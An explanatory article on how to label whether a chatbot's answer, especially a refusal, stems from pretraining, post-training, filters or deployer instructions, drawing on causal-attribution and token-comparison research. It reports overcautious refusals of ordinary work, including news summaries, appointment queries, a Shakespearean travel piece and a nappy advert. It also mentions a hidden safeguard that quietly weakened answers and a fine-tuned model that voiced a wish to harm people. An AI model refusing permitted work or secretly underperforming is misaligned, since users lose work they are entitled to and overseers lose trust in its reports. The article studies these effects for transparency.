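# Reporting whether an AI answer comes from pretraining or post-training

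## How a chatbot's answer is produced, and what a provenance label would say

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developer trains in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, the developer turns that text predictor into an assistant with a particular style and limits. Both phases affect everything the chatbot writes, but readers can't see the effect of either one by looking at an answer. A provenance label would state which phase, or which other part of the system, mainly accounts for a given answer. No company appears to offer such a label in full. The clearest reason to want one is that a chatbot sometimes refuses a request and nobody can explain why.

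The maker of a news app tried to give readers short summaries of articles using the language model that Apple supplies to app developers, with Apple's safety filters relaxed for this kind of work. The filter errors stopped, but the model itself then often refused, the maker reports in *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a post on Apple's developer forum. The reason given in one refusal was "unsafe content" about a political figure's possible influence over the Federal Reserve board, "which is against my guidelines". The model also sometimes refused to summarize rumours about Apple products. An Apple engineer warned against treating the stated reason as an accurate error message.

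Apple is the developer, the app's maker is the deployer, and the reader waiting for a summary is the user. Neither the reader nor the maker can tell why the model declined. Apple may have trained it to avoid political controversy, or it may have learned to do so from ordinary text. The maker's instructions may also have caused the refusal, since they asked for a neutral summary and another refusal described the article as "biased and opinionated". The remedy depends on the cause, because the maker can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon but cannot change Apple's training.

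### From text predictor to assistant

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

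A chatbot produces a refusal the same way it produces any other answer. "I'm sorry, but I can't" is a sequence of tokens that was likely at that point, and the opening words make the rest even more likely.

Pretraining is the first stage that shapes those probabilities. The developer runs the network over real text and, at each position, adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(next token | text so far) over the corpus, which for current models runs to trillions of tokens. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico explainer for non-specialists, points out that this training yields knowledge because a network cannot reliably put "Paris" after "The capital of France is" unless its parameters encode the fact somewhere.

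This phase produces the base model, which behaves oddly when prompted. The New Mexico group gave one, Ministral-3-8B-Base, the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The output looked like part of a homework-help website, with a question from "greta r", a user number and a timestamp from November 2013, and it named no causes. The finished model of the same family treats prompts as requests and answers them with the headings, bold type and numbered lists familiar to chatbot users. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, includes a similar comparison, in which a smaller Ministral base model continues the text of an instruction instead of following it.

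These comparisons slightly overstate the effect of training. The New Mexico group gave the base model the bare prompt but ran the finished model inside its chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, so the models differed in prompt format as well as training. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt is written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. It can also decline requests in that role. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked finished models about themselves without the template, and most of their trained self-description disappeared. Those models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the questions concerned consciousness and identity, so the result may not carry over to refusals by a large commercial system.

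Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text is now a curated set of dialogues in which an assistant replies well. This set is much smaller than the pretraining corpus; Šekrst gives the example of about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion, or roughly one for every 6,700. Someone chose what went into the dialogues, whereas nobody can say why a given sentence turned up in a web-scale corpus. Šekrst counted chatbots' stock denials of being conscious and found them almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the SFT dialogues. A stock phrase like that almost certainly comes from SFT. A developer who wants the assistant to turn down some kind of request can likewise add examples of polite refusals.

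Reinforcement learning (RL) generally follows. The model produces answers, and training makes those that score well on a reward signal more likely. The signal often comes from a reward model, a second network that the developer has trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A method called direct preference optimisation learns from the pairs without a reward model, and some developers instead have an AI system judge answers against written principles. For mathematics and code, a program can simply check the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, warns that a learned judge is itself a model and can be swayed by flattery and padding. So post-training produces some behaviour that the developer wanted and some that it didn't. It may produce a refusal because the developer intended one or only because the reward happened to favour caution, and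 the difference matters to anyone asking what the developer intended.

Pretraining is usually said to supply a model's knowledge, and post-training its way of responding. *Represented but misread* (2026) calls this view influential and cites findings in its favour, including that a few well-chosen examples in the prompt can draw much of a finished model's behaviour out of a base model. The view is a fair first approximation but a poor rule for labelling answers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that pretraining data can contain instructions and that fine-tuning can teach facts. Post-training is also no longer a minor final step, and Anthropic reports that its scale increased substantially during 2025. Some developers now add a stage between the two, so *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, separates "midtraining" data from pretraining data. OpenAI's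 *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes alignment improvements that run from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL, so a refusal with roots in pretraining may still be one that the developer planned.

### What else shapes an answer

Users reach the finished model through a larger system, and several parts of that system can cause a refusal without further training.

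The deployer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The software may also add documents retrieved from a search or a database. In the news app, the article is one such document, and its wording may be what triggers the refusal. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of signs of distress or harmful intent earlier in the conversation, so the same sentence can get an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations, and stricter limits for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18. OpenAI has trained in the ability to move the refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In such a case, post-training made the refusal possible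 and a flag triggered it, though the user would presumably care more about the flag.

Most safety filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. OpenAI describes classifiers for its GPT-5.6 models that monitor the network's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it, as well as scans that block unsafe output in certain conversations. A system can also hand the message to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT may switch models for a single message when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, and that it will tell users which model is active if they ask. Users who do not ask may not know that an answer came from a model with a different training history.

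Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show most clearly how much these layers can do. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos, which only approved organisations can use, answers such requests itself. The two products share the same pretraining and post-training, so neither stage can explain the difference between their responses.

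Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. According to a passage of its system card quoted by Willison (2026), the system would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. It would do this by modifying the prompt, applying "steering vectors" (adjustments to the network's internal activity) or adding a small piece of fine-tuning. Gizmodo reported that, after protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* takes the episode as proof that a published training target does not guarantee how a deployed system behaves, and proposes "system specs" that would cover the whole deployment. The add-on fine-tuning is especially hard to label because it is training by any ordinary definition, but the system would have switched it on only for some requests.

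People outside the developer have little evidence for telling these layers apart. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that Microsoft's cloud service was refusing requests about medical appointments and a job portal, although the business had set the filters for violence and self-harm to their lowest level. People replying on the forum blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot adjust, an oversensitive detector of jailbreak attempts, and a stricter generation of models. When moving to another data-centre region apparently fixed the problem, they also suggested server load and a staggered software update. Nobody in the thread verified any of these explanations. The maker of the news app had a similar clue, because some of the refused articles went through in a different mode, with the filters on and the output in a fixed structure.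 The app ended up making two passes over much of its content, and the model's training was presumably the same in both.

A label with only two values, pretraining and post-training, can't record any of this. Worse, a filter's block or the effect of a deployer's badly written instruction would have to be labeled as one or the other.

### What the label would state

A provenance label therefore needs values for the other parts of the system too, and one for "unknown". For the news app's refusal, it might read "Apple's post-training mainly accounts for this", "the base model would probably have declined as well", or "the app's own instructions led to this". The word "mainly" is difficult because every answer from a finished model depends on both phases of training. It is a claim about their relative contribution, and the label's designers would have to define what that means.

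They would also have to choose how much text each label should cover. Tokens suit the computation, because the network produces a new set of probabilities for each one, but it doesn't help a reader to learn that post-training accounts for the word "cannot". Sentences work better for mixed answers. A reply about a medicine might give a dose that the model learned in pretraining and then advise seeing a doctor because SFT rewarded that kind of ending, and a single label for the whole reply would hide that difference. Refusals are easier to label, since the news app's whole answer, for example, was a single sentence. But the system must first recognise a refusal, and the Apple engineer conceded that software cannot always tell a refusal in ordinary prose from an answer.

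What a provenance label should say depends on who receives it. A user mostly wants to know whether to reword the question or give up. A deployer wants to know whether to change its own settings or take the matter to the developer, and would rather have a machine-readable field than a sentence. Anthropic already returns a reason code when a classifier cuts an answer off, but the code identifies a filter's intervention, not a stage of training. Large buyers have an interest as well. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, lets federal agencies ask vendors about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, filters and changes by resellers. Agencies may also ask about product features that "provide visibility into the provenance of the model's outputs". This could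 include provenance labels, but the same line begins with features that cite sources, so it may mean little more than that.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) covers watermarks and similar marks, which show that an AI system made or altered a piece of content but not why the content came out as it did. Tests of model lineage establish which base model a company built its product on, but not how the product produced any one answer.

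A provenance label is useful only if someone can compute it for a single answer at a cost a live service can afford. Šekrst could trace a sentence through the training stages only because the developers had published their corpora and intermediate models, and notes that this is impossible for frontier models. The label must also help people who investigate incidents or decide lawsuits, who care about "post-training" mainly as a sign that somebody made a choice. Finally, readers must not misread it. A user of the news app could easily mistake "trained refusal" under a story about the Federal Reserve for political censorship, or take "pretraining" to mean that Apple played no part in the result.

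## What it means to say an answer comes from one stage of training

The claim that one phase of training *mainly* accounts for an answer has at least four reasonable meanings. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the label reads "post-training". It could mean any of these:

- But-for: the base model would have answered differently.
- Computation: the changes that fine-tuning made to the network did most of the work of producing the refusal.
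- Data: examples from post-training influenced the refusal more than pretraining text did.
- Intent: the developer meant post-training to produce refusals of this kind.

The readings may well disagree about a refusal to help with a nerve agent. The developer almost certainly covered such requests in post-training, and the refusals in the post-training dialogues are probably the closest match for this answer in the training data. But a base model playing an assistant might also refuse. The intent and data readings would then support the post-training label, and the but-for reading would contradict it.

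### How the readings come apart

The but-for reading has the most exact definition. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a training stage's effect on an output as the difference between two models:

effect of stage *S* = γ(*x*, θ) − γ(*x*, θ without *S*)

Here *x* is the input and θ denotes the parameters of the model the developer trained. "θ without *S*" denotes the parameters the same process would have produced if it had skipped stage *S*. The function γ scores the behaviour, for instance by the log-probability of the answer. When *S* is all of post-training, the model without *S* is the base model, which the developer already has. To find the effect of SFT alone, the developer would have to run RL directly on the base model. Finding the effect of pretraining would require a network that has gone through only post-training.

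Retraining a large model for each comparison would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from a record of the training updates. They use a linear approximation to follow each update's influence through the later ones. They do this only once, after which each new answer needs little extra computation. In small three-stage tests, they compared the estimates with real retraining. The correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages of a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, but only 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a classifier of face photographs. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps since the stage began, which makes pretraining the hardest stage to assess. They leave open whether the method can work on large models.

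Even a perfect estimate would give post-training too much credit for some answers. Given the bare prompt, the Ministral base model named no causes of the First World War. Under a literal but-for test, post-training therefore gets credit for the causes that a finished model lists, even though the facts almost certainly came from pretraining, which is the answer under the data reading. A designer could instead prompt the base model as an assistant and check only whether it gives the same facts as the finished model, or refuses when the finished model does, but someone would then have to decide what counts as the same answer.

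Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure for the computation reading. Their Tuning Contribution measures, from 0 to 1, how much fine-tuning contributes to the network's computation on a given input. They point out that fine-tuning can change the network's intermediate states a lot without visibly changing the next token it predicts. A refusal could therefore get a high score even if the base model would have refused in the same words. Conversely, if the base model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" almost equal probability as opening words, a slight adjustment is enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

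The data reading is hard to apply to RL, because the model writes its own training text and there may be no human-written example to cite. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace a trained behaviour back to particular rollouts, the answers that a model generates during RL. Methods aimed at the behaviour picked out the relevant training steps between four and five times as often as chance would, but a control that used only the size of each update, not the behaviour, did about as well. So the methods could identify when the model was learning, but not which answers had taught it. If that result holds for larger models, a developer could sometimes name RL as the source of a refusal without being able to produce any example that explains it.

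### One set of refusal rates, several labels

People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about which stage of training an answer comes from. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while the finished versions refused 90%. How likely is it that a given refusal by one of the finished models would not have occurred without post-training?

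Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: the chance that an outcome would have failed to occur without some factor, given that the factor and the outcome both did occur. One of their examples is a patient who dies after taking a drug. Nobody can observe the same patient without the drug, so death rates in the two groups usually confine the answer to a range. Write *p*₁ for the refusal rate with post-training and *p*₀ for the rate without it. When *p*₁ is at least as large as *p*₀, the range is

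(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

The formula assumes that neither group was more prone to the outcome to begin with. This assumption is reasonable here because both sets of models received the same requests.

The bounds are easier to see with 100 harmful requests, of which the base model refuses 48 and the finished model refuses 90. If post-training never removes a refusal, all 48 are among the 90, and the other 42, or 47% of the 90, exist only because of post-training. But post-training may well remove some refusals, since developers also train models to stop declining without good reason. In the most extreme case, the base model refused all ten requests that the finished model answers. Only 38 of the base model's refusals then overlap with the finished model's, so 52 of the 90, or 58%, depend on post-training.

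If "mainly" means "more likely than not", these rates don't determine whether to label a refusal "post-training", because the range from 47% to 58% includes 50%. The rates also fall just short of the doubling of risk that courts have often required in cases about harmful exposures.

Average refusal rates are even less useful for harmless requests. The base and finished models both refused about 3% of them. If post-training never removes a refusal, it is responsible for none of the finished models' refusals. Without that assumption, its share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the base and finished models may refuse the same requests or entirely different ones. The news app's problem was a refusal of a harmless request, so average rates would be almost no help to its maker.

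A developer could get tighter bounds by running both models many times on the specific request. If the base model refuses it 5% of the time and the finished model 99%, the probability of necessity lies between 95% and 96%. The range is narrow whenever the finished model almost always refuses, or the base model's rate is small compared with the finished model's. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) offers another way to tighten the bounds, by using what is known about the causal structure to rule out some possibilities.

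A designer might prefer to divide the 90% between the stages. But-for effects are no use for this because they don't add up. Taking away post-training costs 0.42, and taking away pretraining presumably costs the whole 0.90, which makes 1.32 in total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the double counting. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes it as a sum over all the orders in which the contributors could join, with each contributor credited for what it adds when its turn comes. Suppose that post-training alone would produce no refusals:

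| Order | Credit to pretraining | Credit to post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Post-training first | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.21 |

On this calculation pretraining gets more than three quarters of the credit, and the label would read "pretraining" by a wide margin.

That margin depends on two assumptions. The first is that post-training scores zero on its own. A network trained only on dialogues full of polite refusals might learn to print "I'm sorry" by rote, and any refusals it produced would raise post-training's share. Post-training would need to score above 0.48 on its own to get the larger share. The second assumption is that both orders deserve equal weight, although nobody post-trains a model before pretraining it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets the analyst weight the orders, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains how to count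 only those that agree with the known causal structure. With pretraining always first, the split is nearly even, at 0.48 to 0.42. None of these numbers matter under the intent reading. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, all 90 refusals count as trained refusals, including those the base model would have given anyway.

### Stage and intent

Readers may take "post-training" to mean that the company decided something and "pretraining" to mean that it didn't, but stage and intent can combine in four ways:

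| | The developer intended it | The developer did not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer filters unsafe text out of the corpus, or adds text that teaches caution | The model learns to refuse from ordinary writing, or from chatbot transcripts that ended up on the web |
| Post-training | The developer adds examples of polite refusals to requests for weapons | ChatGPT starts mentioning goblins, a habit that OpenAI traced to a training reward |

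The top left cell describes a real practice. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models that learned during pretraining to reflect on safety. In one test of harmful completions, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model, 2.92% on one with this training, and 1.01% on a variant. All three were base models with no supervised fine-tuning. If a refusal from one of the safety-trained models were labeled "pretraining", a user would be wrong to conclude that nobody had planned it.

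Intent also comes in degrees. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, another model with safety built into its pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". It also refused to design an advertisement for nappies, saying it would not help with children's products. The developers wanted a cautious model but presumably did not want these refusals. A single "intended" box would not distinguish the general policy from its misapplications.

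It would therefore be better for a label to give stage and intent separately. They also require different evidence. A developer can investigate the stage by running and comparing models, but the network contains no record of what anyone intended. To establish intent, the developer needs its own documents, such as the guidelines it gave to the people who wrote the training dialogues. Outsiders can only compare a refusal with whatever rules the developer has published. If "trained refusal" means a refusal that post-training was meant to produce, the term also excludes refusals that a developer just as deliberately set out to produce through the pretraining corpus.

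### A character learned in pretraining

The calculations so far treat the two stages as separate contributors. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic describe a closer relationship in the persona selection model, which they published in February 2026. To predict text well, a network has to model the people who write it and the characters who appear in it. Pretraining therefore leaves the network able to continue a text in the voice of a great many personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version of the idea, each training dialogue serves as evidence about what sort of character is speaking, as in Bayes's rule:

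P(character | dialogues) ∝ P(character) × P(dialogues | character)

Pretraining supplies the first factor on the right, and post-training the second.

The best evidence that training selects a type of character comes from traits that nobody trained directly. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it no longer suggested malice. Another model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States had 38 states. In both cases, a person who does the first thing is more likely to do the second, so selecting a type of character would be expected to produce both. There is also evidence inside the networks, where most of the features that represent concepts carry over from base models to finished ones. An "Assistant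 axis", a direction in the network's activity associated with being an assistant, already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds support from a different kind of test, in which simple classifiers detected emotional content from the internal activity of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. This is good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but weaker evidence that it works by choosing a character. Much of the other support consists of explanations for results that were already known, and successful predictions would be more convincing.

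The researchers at Anthropic are unsure how far the model holds. In one experiment they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude gave 88% probability to the side that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other, whereas its base model stayed near even odds in most variants of the test. Claude was completing the user's message, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Other studies have found features that exist only in post-trained models. These made up under 1% of the total in one case, but some concern refusal, the behaviour a provenance label would most often have to explain. Features carried over from pretraining may also be easier for researchers to interpret, which would bias the evidence in the model's favour. Post-training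 may also be able to teach wholly new skills, since small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to have learned to solve them from scratch.

If the persona selection model is roughly right, "pretraining or post-training?" is often a poor question to ask about a refusal. The network learned in pretraining how a scrupulous person turns down a request, and post-training made such a person the character it usually plays. The strict version of the model does allow a clean division, because taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes's rule into a sum. Suppose there are only two characters, one who refuses and one who complies, and the probability of the refusing one is 48% before post-training and 90% after. The log-odds of refusal then rise from −0.08 to 2.20. Measured from even odds, pretraining contributes −0.08 and post-training 2.28, whereas the Shapley split of the same figures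 gave pretraining more than three times as much credit as post-training. This is a third defensible calculation from the same two percentages, and it changes the label to post-training. However, it depends on using even odds as the starting point, and Anthropic considers the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

It also becomes harder to tell whether the developer intended an answer. Training that rewards caution about medicines might select a generally cautious character, who then declines to summarise a story about the Federal Reserve. The developer would have chosen the character without considering that refusal. A label might be more informative if it distinguished "post-training strengthened something the base model already did" from "post-training taught this". The distinction holds even if the two stages work together as the persona selection model describes, though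 a developer would have to study the base model to draw it.

### What an attribution claim has to specify

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, deals with a similar confusion in a neighbouring field. Feature attribution assigns each part of a prompt a share of the responsibility for a model's output. Nguyen argues that these shares have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things, which together make up the "contract". The paper is about parts of the input and does not discuss training stages, but its five elements carry over well by analogy:

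| Element of the contract | What the designer of a provenance label has to settle |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether to explain the probability of refusing at all or of these exact words, and on what scale |
| What stays fixed | Whether the base model gets the same article, instructions and dialogue format |
| Output | Whether the claim covers the whole answer, a sentence or a token |
| Process | How the system generates the answer, and in what order the training stages occurred |
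| Eligible causes | Whether only pretraining and post-training can get credit, or also midtraining, the system prompt and the filters |

Such choices had large effects in Nguyen's experiments. He kept the model, prompts and attribution method fixed, and explained the same token using its raw score, its probability and its log-probability. The three rankings of the prompt's tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Similarly, converting the refusal rates from percentages to log-odds shifted the credit from pretraining to post-training.

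Nguyen also identifies a mistake that he calls the self-attribution fallacy. When a language model predicts a token, some of the credit can go to the tokens it has already generated. In his test on short factual questions, those tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. These figures correctly describe how the model predicted each token, but it would be wrong to conclude that the question mattered less than the model's own words, because the question helped to produce those words.

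Labeling an answer's provenance token by token could lead to the same error. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any base model will continue with "can't". A comparison at each token would attribute the first few words to post-training and everything after them to pretraining, even though the opening made the rest so likely. To avoid this, the developer should let each model write its own answer from the beginning and compare the results.

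The right contract depends on what the person asking wants to know, so Nguyen does not prescribe one for every purpose. The maker of the news app wants to know whether different instructions would help, so the eligible causes must include the instructions. A user who suspects political censorship is asking about intent, and comparing models will not answer that. For the but-for reading, a label could give the comparison itself, so that readers would not have to guess what "mainly" meant: "With this article and these instructions, the finished model refuses in nine of ten attempts and the base model, prompted as an assistant, in three." Those invented figures would put the probability of necessity between 67% and 78%.

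## Comparing the finished model with its earlier stages

A developer normally keeps its base model, so it can give the base model and the finished model the same text and compare their predictions. It can have each model answer many times and count the refusals, or it can take an answer the finished model has already written and check how likely each token was under the base model. The second method takes much less compute, because a network can score every token of an existing text in one pass but has to generate new text one token at a time. It also shows where in the answer the models differ. But its results are easy to misread, especially when the answer is a short refusal.

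### Ranking each token under the base model

Most token comparisons follow the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The finished model answers a question, choosing its most likely token each time. At every position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, then check where it ranks the finished model's next token in its whole vocabulary. They call a position "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

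"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, meaning the chat model's token was also the base model's top choice, and another 14.5% were marginal, meaning it was the base model's second or third choice. The remaining positions were shifted. Their share stayed below 8% in all three pairs of models tested, and in two of those pairs the finished model had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly greetings, linking words and words of caution, such as "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the finished model's choice was usually among the base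 model's top five.

Lin and colleagues took this as support for the usual view, known as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that knowledge comes from pretraining and style from post-training. The method can roughly divide a mixed answer between the two stages, sentence by sentence. In the reply about a medicine, the dose would probably be unshifted and the advice to see a doctor would begin with a shifted token.

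However, an unshifted token doesn't prove that the base model would have given the same fact by itself. The base Llama fluently completed the answer about dogs, but it was given the finished model's opening, "Thank you for asking! The".

The shifted positions tend to be those where the base model is uncertain. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found this in *Nudging*, using a larger Llama 2 on school maths problems. They flagged every position where the base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5. This flagged only 11% of all positions but caught over 80% of the shifted ones. They then had the large base model write answers, with a much smaller finished model supplying a word wherever the large one was uncertain. The combination averaged 57.9 across eleven tests, compared with 33.8 for the large base model alone and 56.7 for its finished version. So most of the benefit of post-training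 can come from a small share of the words.

### Why counting tokens misleads

This is a problem for any label that goes by the share of shifted tokens. Take a refusal of 12 tokens, with invented probabilities:

| | Base model | Finished model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Each of the other eleven | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.054 |
| Whole refusal | 0.016 | 0.54 | 3.54 |

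The last column is the natural logarithm of the finished model's probability divided by the base model's. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the logarithms add up:

log [P_finished(*y* | *x*) / P_base(*y* | *x*)] = Σ log [P_finished(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens) / P_base(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)]

The first token contributes 2.94 of the total of 3.54, or 83%. If the base model ranks at least three other tokens above it, that token is shifted and the other eleven are unshifted. Counting positions would then attribute 92% of the refusal to the base model, and averaging over tokens would produce the label "pretraining", even though the finished model is 34 times as likely as the base model to write this refusal.

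The total log ratio is a better measure than the count, but it has two problems. First, it applies only to one exact wording. A high ratio may only mean that post-training changed the phrasing, because the base model might have refused in other words, such as "No, I won't do that." Second, the total grows with length. A helpful answer of 200 tokens, each with the same slight difference of 0.054, would reach 10.8, three times the figure for the refusal, even though the models' predictions never differed much at any token. Comparing whole answers avoids both problems, and the token scores can still show where the answers diverge.

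Experiments with swapped tokens confirm that a few positions can decide the outcome. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba had a base model solve competition maths problems, but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones chosen by an RL-trained version. Accuracy rose gradually towards that of the RL version. When the team put base-model tokens into the RL version's solutions instead, a similarly small number brought its accuracy down to the base model's level. These swaps are a but-for test on individual tokens. Maths suits the test because a program can check the final answer, but the results apply to refusals only by analogy.

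### Supervised fine-tuning changes more tokens than reinforcement learning

The two main kinds of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), differ greatly in how many of the base model's token predictions they change. The Qwen Pilot Team measured how far the probabilities at each token position had moved from the base model's. Under one RL recipe, more than 83% of positions had hardly changed, and under a stricter one, more than 98%. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the answer.

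Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using a single set of maths questions. They trained one copy of the base model by SFT on another model's worked solutions, and a second copy by RL with a reward for correct answers. The RL copy stayed closer to the base model, and the words that became more likely were mostly logical ones such as "But" and "So". SFT changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

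Post-training also affected answers outside mathematics. On four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction-following and factual accuracy, the base model averaged 45.7, the RL copy 53.2 and the SFT copy 21.1. A provenance label of "post-training" would be correct for one of the SFT copy's worse answers, though presumably nobody intended the decline.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the categories of unshifted, marginal and shifted positions to both methods:

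| | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After RL | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the table shows the effect of one more round of training, not the total change from a base model. Still, the three comparisons agree, and they imply that a label based on counting positions would attribute nearly everything RL does to pretraining. For example, if a developer used RL to make a model more cautious, the only visible change in a refusal might be its first word.

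Researchers agree less about which tokens RL changes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the tokens RL promotes were, on average, about the base model's second choice, and that RL promotes them where the base model was uncertain about the next token. *Sparse but Critical* likewise describes RL as mostly moving probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model, but the less strict of its two recipes also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. Where RL only promotes a second choice, neither "pretraining" nor "post-training" is a good description, because pretraining supplied the option and post-training selected it.

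Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are the main evidence that post-training can change much more than style. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took text from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and checked how often smaller models would have chosen a different token. With an ordinary chat model and its base model, such disagreements become rarer as the answer gets longer. With the reasoning model, they fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, where the reasoning model tends to write "Wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively".

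The smaller models in this comparison had only 1.5 billion parameters, which could explain some of the disagreement. Size is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because a reasoning model of that size, trained on similar data, agreed with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. Most of the words at issue are still stock phrases, but a "Wait" that makes the model recheck a step can change the final answer.

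Hidden reasoning can also make provenance labels misleading. If the reasoning ends with a decision to decline, a base model given that reasoning will probably predict a refusal too. Every token of the visible answer may then be unshifted, even though post-training produced the reasoning that led to it, so the comparison has to start before the reasoning begins.

### Refusals by base models

The previous section's refusal rates, 48% for base models and 90% for finished ones, come from comparing whole answers. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three pairs of models: Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2, and LLaMA 1 with its chat version, Vicuna. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This probably missed some refusals by the base models, whose wording is less predictable.

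They also looked for a shared mechanism. In each model, they subtracted the network's average internal activity on 32 harmless requests from its average on 32 harmful ones, and used the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activity raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%. A direction taken from the finished model also worked on the base model. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, fine-tuning most likely strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

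Meta, by contrast, had pretrained LLaMA 1 on text from before the release of ChatGPT. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. When the researchers added its own refusal direction, it often responded that it did not understand or was not capable, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. The refusal directions also transferred less well between the two models. This could be because LLaMA 1's pretraining data contained little or no chatbot text, or because it was a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction.

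Newer base models also refuse, at widely varying rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often three of them refused when given 200 harmful requests directly. A Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The finished version of each refused more. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for the base models it covers.

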